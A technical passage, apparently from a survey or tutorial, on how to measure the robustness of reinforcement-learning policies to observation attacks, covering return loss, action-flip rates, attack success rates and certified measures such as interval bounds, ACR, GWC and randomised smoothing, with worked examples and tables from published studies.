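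Larger rises in the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues are much harder to attribute to chance. Their SA-PPO policy for Ant averaged 4,292 on clean observations and 4,986 under random noise, a difference of about eight standard errors. On Walker2d, SA-PPO rose from 4,487 to 4,875 under the critic attack. These policies evidently did not choose the best actions on clean observations, and the perturbations happened to push them towards better ones. The Ant policy had plenty of room to improve, since ordinary PPO reached 5,687 on the same task.

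A negative return loss, meaning that return rose under attack, shows only that the attack did worse than leaving the observations unchanged. The adversary always has that option, so the worst-case return can't be higher than the clean return. The Ant policy whose return rose by almost 700 under random noise lost more than 5,500 under PA-AD.

### Collapsed policies with no return loss

A policy can also have no return loss because it has little return to lose. RADIAL provides a clear case. During training, it calculates the range that each action's Q-value can take under any perturbation within the budget. It then penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action and those of worse actions. To be safe it also demands a margin, equal to a fraction $c$ of the difference between the two Q-values. The default is $c = 0.5$, and Oikarinen and colleagues tried other settings on two Atari games,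 with returns measured under PGD:

| Game | $c$ | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| BankHeist | 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| RoadRunner | 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner | 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

With $c = 0.75$, the return loss is zero at every budget. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the requirement was too strict and that training collapsed to a simple policy with a lower return. A policy that takes the same actions whatever it sees loses no return when its observations are perturbed, like the constant policies in the three-state example. Dividing the loss by the clean return would still give zero, so it wouldn't reveal the lower return.

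Training on attacked observations can have a similar effect. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO policy for Hopper with the critic attack active at every training step. Its clean return was 6.1, and its lowest return under attack was 3.6. The loss of 2.5 is almost a thousand times smaller than the ordinary policy's 2,434, but the robot could hardly move. The trade-off was milder in the 2021 study, where SA-PPO's clean return on Hopper fell from 3,705 to 1,436 with the largest penalty for changed actions.

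Comparing policies by their return under attack avoids this mistake, as long as they perform the same task. In RoadRunner at 5/255, the default RADIAL policy loses 20,675 points and the collapsed one loses none, yet the default scores almost five times as much. The default policy has the higher return on both games at every budget in the table. Its return could fall below the collapsed policy's at a large enough budget or under a stronger attack than PGD, and the collapsed policy would then be the better choice against that attacker.

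## The action-flip rate and other measures of changed behaviour

Return loss doesn't show how many of the policy's actions an attack changed. The *action-flip rate* is the share of time steps at which the policy's top action on the perturbed observation differs from its top action on the clean one:

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a^*(\hat s_t) \ne a^*(s_t)\bigr], \qquad a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

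Here $s_t$ is the clean observation at step $t$, $\hat s_t$ is the perturbed one, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a PPO policy, the action probabilities replace the Q-values. A policy that always takes the same action has a flip rate of zero at every budget, so the flip rate, like return loss, means little without the clean return.

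When a test covers several episodes, the flip rate depends on how they are averaged. Suppose an attack flips 100 of 1,000 actions in one episode and 60 of 100 in another. Pooling all the steps gives a flip rate of 14.5%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 35%. The difference matters because attacks often shorten episodes.

### Clean episodes and attacked episodes

The formula doesn't specify which states to use. For the *clean-episode flip rate*, the experimenter runs the policy without an attack and records its observations, then applies the attack to each one and checks whether the top action changes. The policy never carries out the changed action. For the *attacked-episode flip rate*, the policy acts on the perturbed observations, and at every state it reaches, the experimenter also computes the action the policy would have taken on the clean observation.

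These two rates can differ greatly. Consider two robots whose episodes last 100 steps. The door robot walks 20 steps to a door, opens it with a single action and walks on for 79 steps. An attack can change its action only at the door. The beam robot walks 20 steps on flat ground and then 80 steps along a narrow beam, where an attack can change every action. One wrong step makes it fall, and it then lies still whatever it observes.

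| | Clean-episode flip rate | Attacked-episode flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Door robot | 1% | 80% |
| Beam robot | 80% | 1% |

Under attack, the door robot never opens the door, so the attack flips its action at each of the remaining 80 steps. The beam robot falls at the first flip and has no more actions to flip. If its episode ended at the fall, its attacked-episode rate would be one in 21, or 4.8%.

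A failure similar to the door robot's occurs on Atari. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from one random state and added it to every observation of another episode. In CrazyClimber, the perturbation kept pushing the policy towards the same action, and the agent got stuck in a state where any other action would probably have freed it.

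For every pair of actions, Korkmaz measured the share $P_{\text{shift}}(a,b)$ of steps at which the policy would have taken $a$ on the clean observation but took $b$ under attack. Adding up the entries with $a \ne b$ gives the attacked-episode flip rate. Korkmaz also compared how often the policy chose each action in clean episodes with how often it would have chosen that action in attacked episodes if it had seen the clean observations. The frequencies were similar in RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot but differed greatly in Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber. In Pong, for example, the attack evidently led the policy into different situations, so a flip rate measured in clean episodes could describe the attacked game poorly.

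Action frequencies can't replace the flip rate. If a policy moves up half the time and down half the time, and an attack swaps the two, the frequencies stay the same while every action flips. Comparing the action at step 50 of a clean episode with the action at step 50 of a separate attacked episode doesn't reliably measure the flip rate either, because after the first flip the two episodes may be in different states, where different actions can both be correct.

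If the game and the attack are deterministic and both episodes start from the same state, the episodes pass through the same states until the first flip. The two flip rates are therefore either both zero or both positive.

The clean-episode rate is useful for comparing attacks on one policy, because every attack is applied to the same observations. The attacked-episode rate is calculated from the actions that led to the return under attack. It is also fairer to a learned adversary, which may use earlier perturbations to bring the policy into a vulnerable state.

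### Attack success rate, attack rate and agreement

Research on image classifiers uses "flip rate" in a similar sense. *A Novel Fractional-Order Accelerated Gradient Descent Method for Nonlinear Optimization* (2026), for example, reports flip rates for a posture classifier when images are brightened, rotated or blurred. Reinforcement learning papers often report related counts under other names.

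Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker to decide at each step whether to perturb the observation. They use two ratios, shown here without their rounding:

$$r_s = \frac{N_a}{N_s}, \qquad r_a = \frac{N_s}{N_t}.$$

$N_t$ is the number of steps so far, $N_s$ is the number of steps attacked, and $N_a$ is the number of attacked steps at which the action changed. The *attack success rate* $r_s = N_a/N_s$ is the share of attacked steps at which the action changed, and the *attack rate* $r_a = N_s/N_t$ is the share of steps attacked. If the policy acts on the current observation alone, its action can flip only at attacked steps, so the flip rate over the whole episode is $r_s r_a = N_a/N_t$. The table adds this product to the three Pong examples.

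| Attack success rate | Attack rate | Flip rate | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 56% | −9.38 |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | −8.69 |
| 98% | 4% | 3.9% | −11.44 |

The attack success rates are almost equal, but the flip rates differ by a factor of 14. The return is lowest where the flip rate is lowest, so neither rate can substitute for measuring return loss. With stacked frames, the product can be too low, because an altered frame may change the action at later steps that the attacker does not perturb.

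Li and colleagues trained their attacker partly on the difference $r_s - r_a$, which rewards success and penalises frequent attacks. An attacker that perturbs 4% of steps and succeeds every time scores 0.96. One that perturbs every step and succeeds 4% of the time scores −0.96, although both flip 4% of the actions. The score helps judge how selective an attacker is, but it doesn't measure how stable the policy is.

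The attack success rate also depends on when the attacker acts. Some attackers wait until the policy strongly prefers its best action to its worst. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this rule relies on action probabilities and works only for tasks with discrete actions. Li and colleagues describe an opposite rule, under which the attacker acts when the Q-values vary little between actions. Flips are generally easier when the values are close, so the second rule tends to produce a higher success rate against the same policy.

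"Success rate" can also refer to a different measure. *RAT* (2024) studies attacks that make a robot behave in a way chosen by the attacker, and counts a trial as a success if the relevant object ends up close enough to a goal position. Its success rate is the share of trials that succeed, regardless of how many actions the attack changed.

*Targeted success* requires the policy to take a particular action chosen by the attacker. If that action differs from the one the policy takes on the clean observation, every targeted success is also a flip, so the targeted success rate can't exceed the ordinary attack success rate. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that many attacks aim only for some suboptimal action, not the worst one.

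If a policy has 18 actions and all replacements are equally likely, a flip lands on a given other action one time in 17, or 5.9%. An untargeted attack can favour one replacement far more than this. In Korkmaz's experiments, 38% of flips in BankHeist, which has 18 actions, went to a single action, as did 71% in CrazyClimber. Reporting the most common replacement along with the flip rate reveals this pattern.

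*Action agreement* is one minus the flip rate. In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) call it the "action consistency ratio" and use it to measure how hard an attack is to notice, since a bystander sees the policy's actions but not its observations. High agreement is good for their attacker, but an evaluator would read it as a sign of a stable policy. Their abbreviation, ACR, is also the usual one for the action certification rate, which counts only the steps where no perturbation within the budget can change the action. Action agreement under one attack does not show whether other perturbations would change the action.

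### Near-ties and duplicate actions

A flip between two actions with almost equal Q-values may only reflect an arbitrary choice. In Pong, for example, the policy may rate "up" at 0.402 and "down" at 0.401 while the ball is far away. Exact ties are worse, because the software picks whichever tied action comes first in its list, and a tiny rounding difference can change the choice. Running each clean observation through the network twice, under the test conditions, shows how many flips occur without any perturbation.

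One remedy is to ignore replacements that the policy itself rates as nearly equal:

$$F_\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[Q(s_t, a^*(s_t)) - Q(s_t, a^*(\hat s_t)) > \delta\bigr].$$

Both Q-values are computed from the clean observation. With $\delta = 0.01$, the example above doesn't count as a flip. The choice of $\delta$ depends on the reward scale, and the Q-values are only the network's estimates, so $F_\delta$ is best reported alongside the ordinary flip rate.

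Duplicate actions cause many near-ties. In RoadRunner, "left" and "left with fire" both move the player directly left, and Korkmaz combined them when counting shifts towards that movement. Common Atari software gives the Pong policy six actions for three paddle movements, each with or without the fire button. The two versions have the same effect during a rally, so a well-trained DQN gives them nearly the same Q-value. If every replacement were equally likely, one flip in five would leave the paddle's movement unchanged. Merging duplicate actions before counting flips removes these cases.

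Some actions are duplicates only in certain states. When a paddle is at the top of the screen, moving up and staying still have the same effect. In Space Invaders, firing does nothing while the previous shot is still on the screen. If the emulator can save and restore its state, the experimenter can try both actions from the same state and compare the results. This takes longer than merging labels, and it may miss differences that appear only several steps later.

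### Repeated actions

An Atari policy typically chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it in between, so 100 decisions cover 400 frames. If ten decisions flip, the flip rate is 10%, whether the experimenter counts decisions (10 of 100) or frames (40 of 400). Dividing the ten flipped decisions by 400 frames mixes the two units and gives 2.5%.

In some Atari tests, the emulator also ignores a new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The policy's chosen action may then flip without affecting the game, or a flipped action may be repeated after the policy has chosen a different one. The flip rate can be computed from chosen actions to measure the network's response, or from executed actions to measure what happened in the game.

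### Policies that choose at random

For a policy that samples its actions, two samples can differ even when the observation is the same. If the policy assigns probabilities $p$ to its actions, two independent samples differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p(a)^2 .$$

When a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independently sampled actions differ 54% of the time. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an action sampled from the clean distribution differs from one sampled from the perturbed distribution 57% of the time. The perturbation accounts for only three of those percentage points.

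Subtracting the 54% baseline can hide a real change in behaviour. If a perturbation makes the policy take the first action every time, samples from the original and perturbed distributions differ only 40% of the time, which is 14 points below the baseline, although the policy's behaviour has changed considerably. Using the same random number for both samples removes much of the noise, but the disagreement rate may then depend on how the program turns random numbers into actions.

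Comparing only the most probable actions avoids sampling but ignores how much the probabilities change. If a policy has two actions, a perturbation that lowers the first action's probability from 51% to 49% counts as a flip, but one that lowers it from 99% to 51% doesn't.

*Total variation* compares the two distributions directly:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)| .$$

Total variation ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. Between action probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.1. This is also the lowest possible rate of disagreement between actions sampled from the two distributions, however the samples are paired. For a deterministic policy, total variation is 1 at a flip and 0 otherwise, so its average over time steps equals the flip rate. It is therefore the natural extension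 of the flip rate to policies that sample their actions.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs changes by ratios of probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

Its value depends on which distribution comes first, and it has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the perturbed policy never takes an action that the clean policy sometimes takes, so it can't measure flips of a deterministic policy. In the example with three actions it is 0.023. Zhang and colleagues use it in training because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, and because it limits total variation through the inequality

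$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}} .$$

For the example, the right-hand side is 0.107, just above the true value of 0.1.

### Policies with memory

A policy with memory acts on its current observation and on information stored from earlier ones. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the policy eventually took about four seconds on average to make each turn of the cube, roughly 1.6 seconds less than it took for the first turn. The experimenters also tested the policy by erasing its memory partway through a trial, which can change the next action even if the observation is correct.

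Suppose an attacker perturbs only the first observation of a 100-step episode, and the policy has memory. The first action stays the same, but the corrupted memory changes the actions at steps 5, 6 and 7. If the experimenter compares clean and perturbed observations at each step using the same memory for both, the flip rate is zero. To detect the delayed changes, the experimenter can run a second copy of the policy that receives only clean observations from the attacked episode and builds its own memory. Comparing the two copies gives a flip rate of 3%. The first method measures the attack's immediate effect and the second measures its accumulated effect, and both are worth reporting.

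Each extra calculation must leave the tested policy's memory unchanged, or the measurement will alter later actions. A stack of four frames is a short memory, so the copy's stack must contain only clean frames. Some software avoids the problem by excluding policies with recurrent memory. For example, the observation attack in *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing robust reinforcement learning, which searches for an input that changes the policy network's current output, requires a network without recurrent memory.

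### Continuous actions

A robot policy outputs quantities such as torques, and almost any perturbation changes them slightly. Counting every numerical difference would give a flip rate close to 100%, so researchers measure how far the action moves. For a deterministic policy $\mu$, the mean *action distance* is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\mu(\hat s_t) - \mu(s_t)\| .$$

The choice of norm and units affects the measured change in action, as it does for observations. Dividing each motor's action by its allowed range prevents a motor with large torques from dominating the result. The experimenter should also apply each motor's limits before measuring, because the policy's output can change without changing the executed action. If a motor accepts values up to 1, outputs of 1.2 and 1.5 both become 1.

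An experimenter can turn the distance into a flip rate by counting the steps at which the action moves by more than a threshold $c$. The choice of threshold can change which policy looks more robust. Suppose one policy's action moves by 0.09 at every step, while another's moves by 0.9 at one step in ten and stays the same otherwise. Both have a mean distance of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.05, their flip rates are 100% and 10%, but with a threshold of 0.1 they are 0% and 10%. Plotting the flip rate against the threshold avoids having to pick one value. If a single value is necessary, it is better to base it on the robot's mechanical tolerance than to pick a round number.

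If a policy samples from a normal distribution and the perturbation changes only the mean, the KL divergence is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. For a single torque, the divergence is the squared change in the mean divided by twice the variance. If the mean moves by 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 0.125 and the total variation is about 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same movement gives a divergence of 0.005 and a total variation of about 0.04. A noisier policy can therefore appear more stable even though its mean action moves just as far. When the robot always executes the mean action, as in many evaluations, action distance is the more relevant measure.

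Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IronMan*, measured action distance for a robot policy that generates its actions from a video model. They took one task from each of four groups in the LIBERO robot benchmark and fixed the robot's starting state. The policy produced 32 actions from the clean first image and carried them out without observing again. They repeated this with changes to the camera viewpoint, lighting, background or sensor noise, using ten versions of each change per task. Action distance was the mean absolute difference between the actions in each changed run and the same policy's actions in the clean run.

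Their policy starts from random noise each time it generates actions, so they fixed the random seeds to keep two runs on the same image from differing. The policy received no new images during the 32 steps, so its later actions couldn't depend on where earlier ones had taken it. This avoided the problem of clean and attacked episodes visiting different states.

IronMan had a lower median action distance than the baseline for all four kinds of change, with the smallest improvement for backgrounds. Separate tests of complete tasks showed a similar pattern: IronMan's success rate exceeded that of a version without its information bottleneck by 17 percentage points under sensor noise, about 15 under new viewpoints and 6 under new lighting, but only 1 under new backgrounds. However, the action-distance test covered only four starting states and no later stages, such as grasping an object. The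 changes were also ordinary visual variations, rather than the most damaging perturbations a search could find within a budget.

For planning controllers, one can check whether noise changes the top-ranked candidate action, a comparison that lies between those used for discrete and continuous actions. Qiao and colleagues gave a learned world model a set of candidate actions and recorded which one it predicted would have the largest effect. They then repeated this with three noisy images of each of the same 100 states. In PushT, the top candidate stayed the same in 45.3% of comparisons for the baseline model and 93.0% for their full method, giving flip rates of 54.7% and 7.0%. These rates measure changes in the model's ranking, and the action the planner finally executes may change more or less often.

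In the other test environment, TwoRoom, the baseline agreed with its clean choices 58% of the time and an intermediate version of the method did so 60% of the time. With only 100 states, that difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the candidates that the intermediate version chose under noise had much better physical results, with an average shortfall from the best available effect of 0.088, against 0.162 for the baseline. The agreement rate can miss such a difference because it doesn't measure how good the clean choices were.

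### Controls for a flip rate

Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the attack exploits a particular weakness or whether almost any disturbance changes the action. If the attack flips 40% of actions and noise flips 35%, the policy is unstable in general, but if noise flips only 1%, the policy is unusually sensitive to the attack's direction. Korkmaz used random directions of equal L2 size as a control when measuring return loss, and the same control works for flips.

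The noise must match the attack in more than the maximum change per entry. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ typically has only 58% of the L2 norm of an FGSM perturbation that changes every entry by $\epsilon$. Randomly adding $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each entry makes the noise the same size as the FGSM perturbation in all four norms, apart from the effects of clipping.

Another reference point is the flip rate that random actions would produce, which rises with the number of actions. If the perturbed policy chose uniformly at random, its action would differ from the clean one 67% of the time with three actions, 83% with the six in Space Invaders, and 94% with 18. For targeted attacks on Space Invaders, the highest action agreement that the 2023 study by Li and colleagues highlights is 32.59%, so even this comparatively inconspicuous attack changed 67% of actions.

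The flip rate can also be low simply because the policy chooses one action most of the time. Suppose a policy moves up at 90% of steps and down at 10%, on both clean and perturbed observations, but the two choices are independent. They still agree 82% of the time, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The flip rate is only 18%, even though the perturbed choices contain no information about the clean ones. Comparing the measured agreement with the agreement expected from the action frequencies reveals this problem.

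Finally, the gap between the top two action values helps explain why two policies have different flip rates. Raw gaps generally aren't comparable between networks, because multiplying all of a network's Q-values by ten makes every gap ten times larger without changing any action. Dividing the gaps by the typical spread of that network's Q-values removes this effect, but the flip rate also depends on how sensitive the network is to its input.

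*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) limits that sensitivity through the design of the network. Its method, SortRL, prevents any action score from changing by more than the largest change to any entry of the observation. Within a budget $\epsilon$, the top score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up can rise by at most $\epsilon$, so the action cannot flip if the gap between them exceeds $2\epsilon$, which is about 0.008 at a budget of 1/255.

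Nie and colleagues also define a policy's *robust radius* at a state as the L-infinity distance to the nearest observation that changes its action. Ignoring states exactly on the boundary, the share of states in a clean episode with a radius below $\epsilon$ is the highest clean-episode flip rate that any attack could reach within that budget. Running an attack gives only a lower bound on this share. For SortRL, half the gap is a lower bound on the radius, so an experimenter can use the gaps to compute an upper bound on the flip rate without running an attack.

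## Certified measures: what no perturbation can change

An attack can show that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust, because an untried perturbation may still do harm. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that holds for every perturbation within the budget. Some certificates apply to a single action, others to the return of a whole episode.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range for each number through the network instead of a single value. At the input, entry $i$ ranges from $s_i - \epsilon$ to $s_i + \epsilon$. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$. If the input ranges have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie between

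$$Wm + b - |W|\,r \qquad \text{and} \qquad Wm + b + |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. Most of these networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. At the last layer, every action has a lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ on its Q-value. If the preferred action's lower bound is higher than every other action's upper bound, no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

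Here is a tiny network that observes one number $x$ and chooses between two actions:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \quad Q(\text{up}) = h_2 - h_1 + 0.2, \quad Q(\text{down}) = h_1 .$$

At $x = 0.5$, moving up has a Q-value of 0.7 and moving down 0.5, so the policy moves up. IBP gives these ranges for two budgets:

| Quantity | $\epsilon = 0.02$ | $\epsilon = 0.06$ |
|---|---|---|
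| $h_1$ | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| $h_2$ | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| $Q(\text{up})$ | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| $Q(\text{down})$ | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Certificate for "up" | Yes, 0.64 > 0.52 | No, 0.52 < 0.56 |

The proof fails at 0.06, yet no perturbation of that size can change the action. For positive $x$, $Q(\text{up})$ is $x + 0.2$, so it exceeds $Q(\text{down})$ by 0.2. The lower bound of 0.52 combines the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$, which would require $x$ to be 0.44 and 0.56 at the same time. Even the exact ranges, which are 0.64 to 0.76 and 0.44 to 0.56 at $\epsilon = 0.06$, would start to overlap at $\epsilon = 0.1$, because the lowest $Q(\text{up})$ and the highest $Q(\text{down})$ occur at different values of $x$.

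In deep networks such errors can build up from layer to layer. Convex relaxations, which Zhang and colleagues used, track some of the dependencies between units and usually give tighter bounds, but take more computation. The structure of the network also helps. Oikarinen and colleagues used networks that add a common state value to a separate advantage for each action. They bounded only the advantages, since a change in the common value shifts all the Q-values equally and can't alter their order.

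Nie and colleagues avoid the build-up with a network called SortRL. Each unit adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum with weights $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$, where $\rho$ is at least 0 and below 1. If no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, no sorted value does either. The weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so the sum also moves by at most $\epsilon$. This holds at every layer, so half the gap between the top two scores is a certificate after a single pass through the network. An experimenter can't apply this certificate to an ordinary policy, so Nie and colleagues had to train a SortRL network to imitate one.

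### The action certification rate

The *action certification rate* (ACR) is the share of time steps at which the proof succeeds:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\,\underline{Q}(s_t, a^*_t) > \max_{a \ne a^*_t} \overline{Q}(s_t, a)\Bigr], \qquad a^*_t = a^*(s_t).$$

An attack within the budget can flip actions only at steps without a certificate, so on the same states and at the same budget the flip rate $F$ satisfies

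$$F \le 1 - \text{ACR}.$$

Suppose the bounds certify 900 of 1,000 steps and an attack flips 30 of the other 100. The highest flip rate any attack could reach on the 1,000 states is then between 3% and 10%. At each of the 70 undecided steps, either a better attack would succeed or the bounds are too loose to certify the step.

The inequality can fail if the ACR comes from clean episodes and the flip rate from attacked ones. The door robot described earlier could have an ACR of 99% in clean episodes and still have 80% of its actions flip once an attack stops it from opening the door. The exception is a deterministic game with a clean ACR of 100%. No action can flip, so the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and the clean return is certified as well. Zhang and colleagues certified the action at every frame of their Pong episodes.

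A low ACR is much harder to interpret. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained DQN policies using SA-DQN, a method that adds a penalty when a perturbation can bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the preferred action. One version uses PGD to search for such perturbations, and another uses a convex relaxation to bound their effect. The table shows results at a budget of 1/255.

| Policy | Pong, return under PGD | Pong, ACR | Freeway, return under PGD | Freeway, ACR |
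|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, trained with PGD | 21.0 | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, trained with convex relaxation | 21.0 | 1.000 | 30.0 | 1.000 |

On Pong, a policy that lost every point and one that won every point both have an ACR of 0. The winning policy, trained with PGD, may be almost as robust as the one with an ACR of 1, but its bounds are too wide to prove it. Training with the relaxation keeps the bounds narrow because the penalty depends on them. ACR therefore measures the policy and the bounding method together, and comparisons favour policies trained on similar bounds. Published values for the same method can also differ. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues reported an ACR of 0.475 and Oikarinen and colleagues reported 0.602.

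For continuous actions, the useful certificate is an upper bound on how far a perturbation can move the action. Zhang and colleagues computed this bound for DDPG policies on five MuJoCo tasks. Their robust training made it a few times smaller on all five.

### Greedy and exhaustive worst cases

ACR doesn't take reward into account. The *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC), which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same bounds to produce a return. The experimenter runs an episode and does the following at each step:

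1. Compute each action's clean Q-value and its lower and upper bounds.
2. Find the highest lower bound, and keep every action whose upper bound is at least that high.
3. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the lowest clean Q-value. For policies that output probabilities, take the one with the lowest clean probability.
4. Add the reward to the total and continue from the new state.

For example, suppose "up" has a Q-value of 0.7 with bounds of 0.6 and 0.8, "stay" has 0.5 with bounds of 0.45 and 0.65, and "down" has 0.1 with bounds of 0 and 0.3. The highest lower bound, 0.6, rules out "down" but not "stay", so the paddle stays where it is. The procedure never searches for a perturbation, and the computation it needs grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

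The *absolute worst-case reward* (AWC) is the lowest return found by following every remaining action at every step. If two actions remain at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences to search. When the policy and the game are deterministic, AWC is a lower bound on the worst-case return, because the search includes every sequence that an attacker could cause.

GWC is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return. It can be too low because the bounds may fail to rule out an action that no perturbation can produce. In the tiny network above, GWC at $\epsilon = 0.06$ would select the move down, which no attacker could make the policy take. It can also be too high because a Q-value assumes that the policy acts normally from the next step onwards. GWC would select the stumble for the walking robot near the ledge, as the RS attack did, and miss the fall. Errors in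 the Q-values can also make it less accurate. A low action probability shows only that the policy rarely takes an action, not how much harm the action does.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on Freeway, using their RADIAL-DQN policy. To limit the computation AWC needed, they checked only whether the chicken earned its first reward within 80 frames. GWC and AWC agreed in every episode at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, presumably in units of 1/255. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the other three. GWC can't be lower than AWC, because AWC's search includes the greedy sequence. ACR followed AWC less closely.

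The agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy for a greedy method. With a single reward and only 80 frames, an early mistake has little time to cause a larger loss later. The agreement doesn't establish that GWC is close to the worst case over a full game of RoadRunner or BankHeist.

### Where the measures disagree

The same 2021 study reports ACR, GWC and return under PGD attack for several policies, averaged over 20 episodes. RADIAL-A3C applies RADIAL to a policy trained with A3C.

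| Game | Policy | ACR, 1/255 | GWC, 1/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 0.998 | 33.25 | 33.35 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,196.5 | 1,237 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 0.718 | 851.5 | 975 | 712 |
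| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 0.602 | 0 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 0.994 | 45,770 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

The certified and attack results disagree most for SA-DQN on RoadRunner. The bounds certify 60% of its actions and GWC is 0, yet PGD hardly lowers its return. An attacker may be unable to cause some of the uncertified actions, but a stronger attack than PGD might also bring the return close to 0. The worst-case return could be anywhere between 0 and about 44,300, and only tighter bounds or stronger attacks could narrow that range.

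For RADIAL-DQN on the same game, the three measures agree well. Its GWC is higher than its return under PGD. A lower bound on the return under attack could not be higher, but the difference here is within sampling error.

On Pong, SA-DQN has a perfect ACR at 1/255 but loses almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL-DQN has a lower ACR at 1/255 but wins every point at 5/255. These results are consistent because a certificate for 1/255 doesn't cover a perturbation five times as large. RADIAL-DQN's 21 points at 5/255 come from one attack, so they aren't a certified return.

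Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that GWC is a better indicator of robust performance than ACR, and cite Freeway and Pong as games where SA-DQN has the higher ACR but RADIAL-DQN has the higher GWC. Their figures support this only weakly. On Pong, both policies have a GWC of 21.0, so GWC does not predict SA-DQN's collapse at 5/255. On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN's higher GWC reflects its higher clean return (33.2 against 30.0), as neither policy loses any return at 1/255.

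For policies trained without any robustness method, GWC can be much more pessimistic than the score under PGD. An ordinary A3C policy won every point of Pong under PGD at 3/255, yet its GWC at only 1/255 was −21. On BankHeist, ordinary A3C scored 1,102.5 under PGD at 1/255, but its GWC was 0.5. Either PGD missed very damaging perturbations or the bounds failed to rule out actions that no perturbation could cause.

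### The certified radius of an action

*Randomised smoothing* changes the policy so that bounds on the network's layers aren't needed. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry of the observation. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy observations, so an average over the noise can't change abruptly, however irregular the network is.

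Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average each action's Q-value over the noise and take the action with the highest average:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, Q(s+\Delta, a).$$

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The smoothed policy keeps its action under any perturbation whose L2 size is below the *certified radius*

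$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius is 0.026. If the attacker changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame equally, the certificate covers changes of at most 0.08 grey levels.

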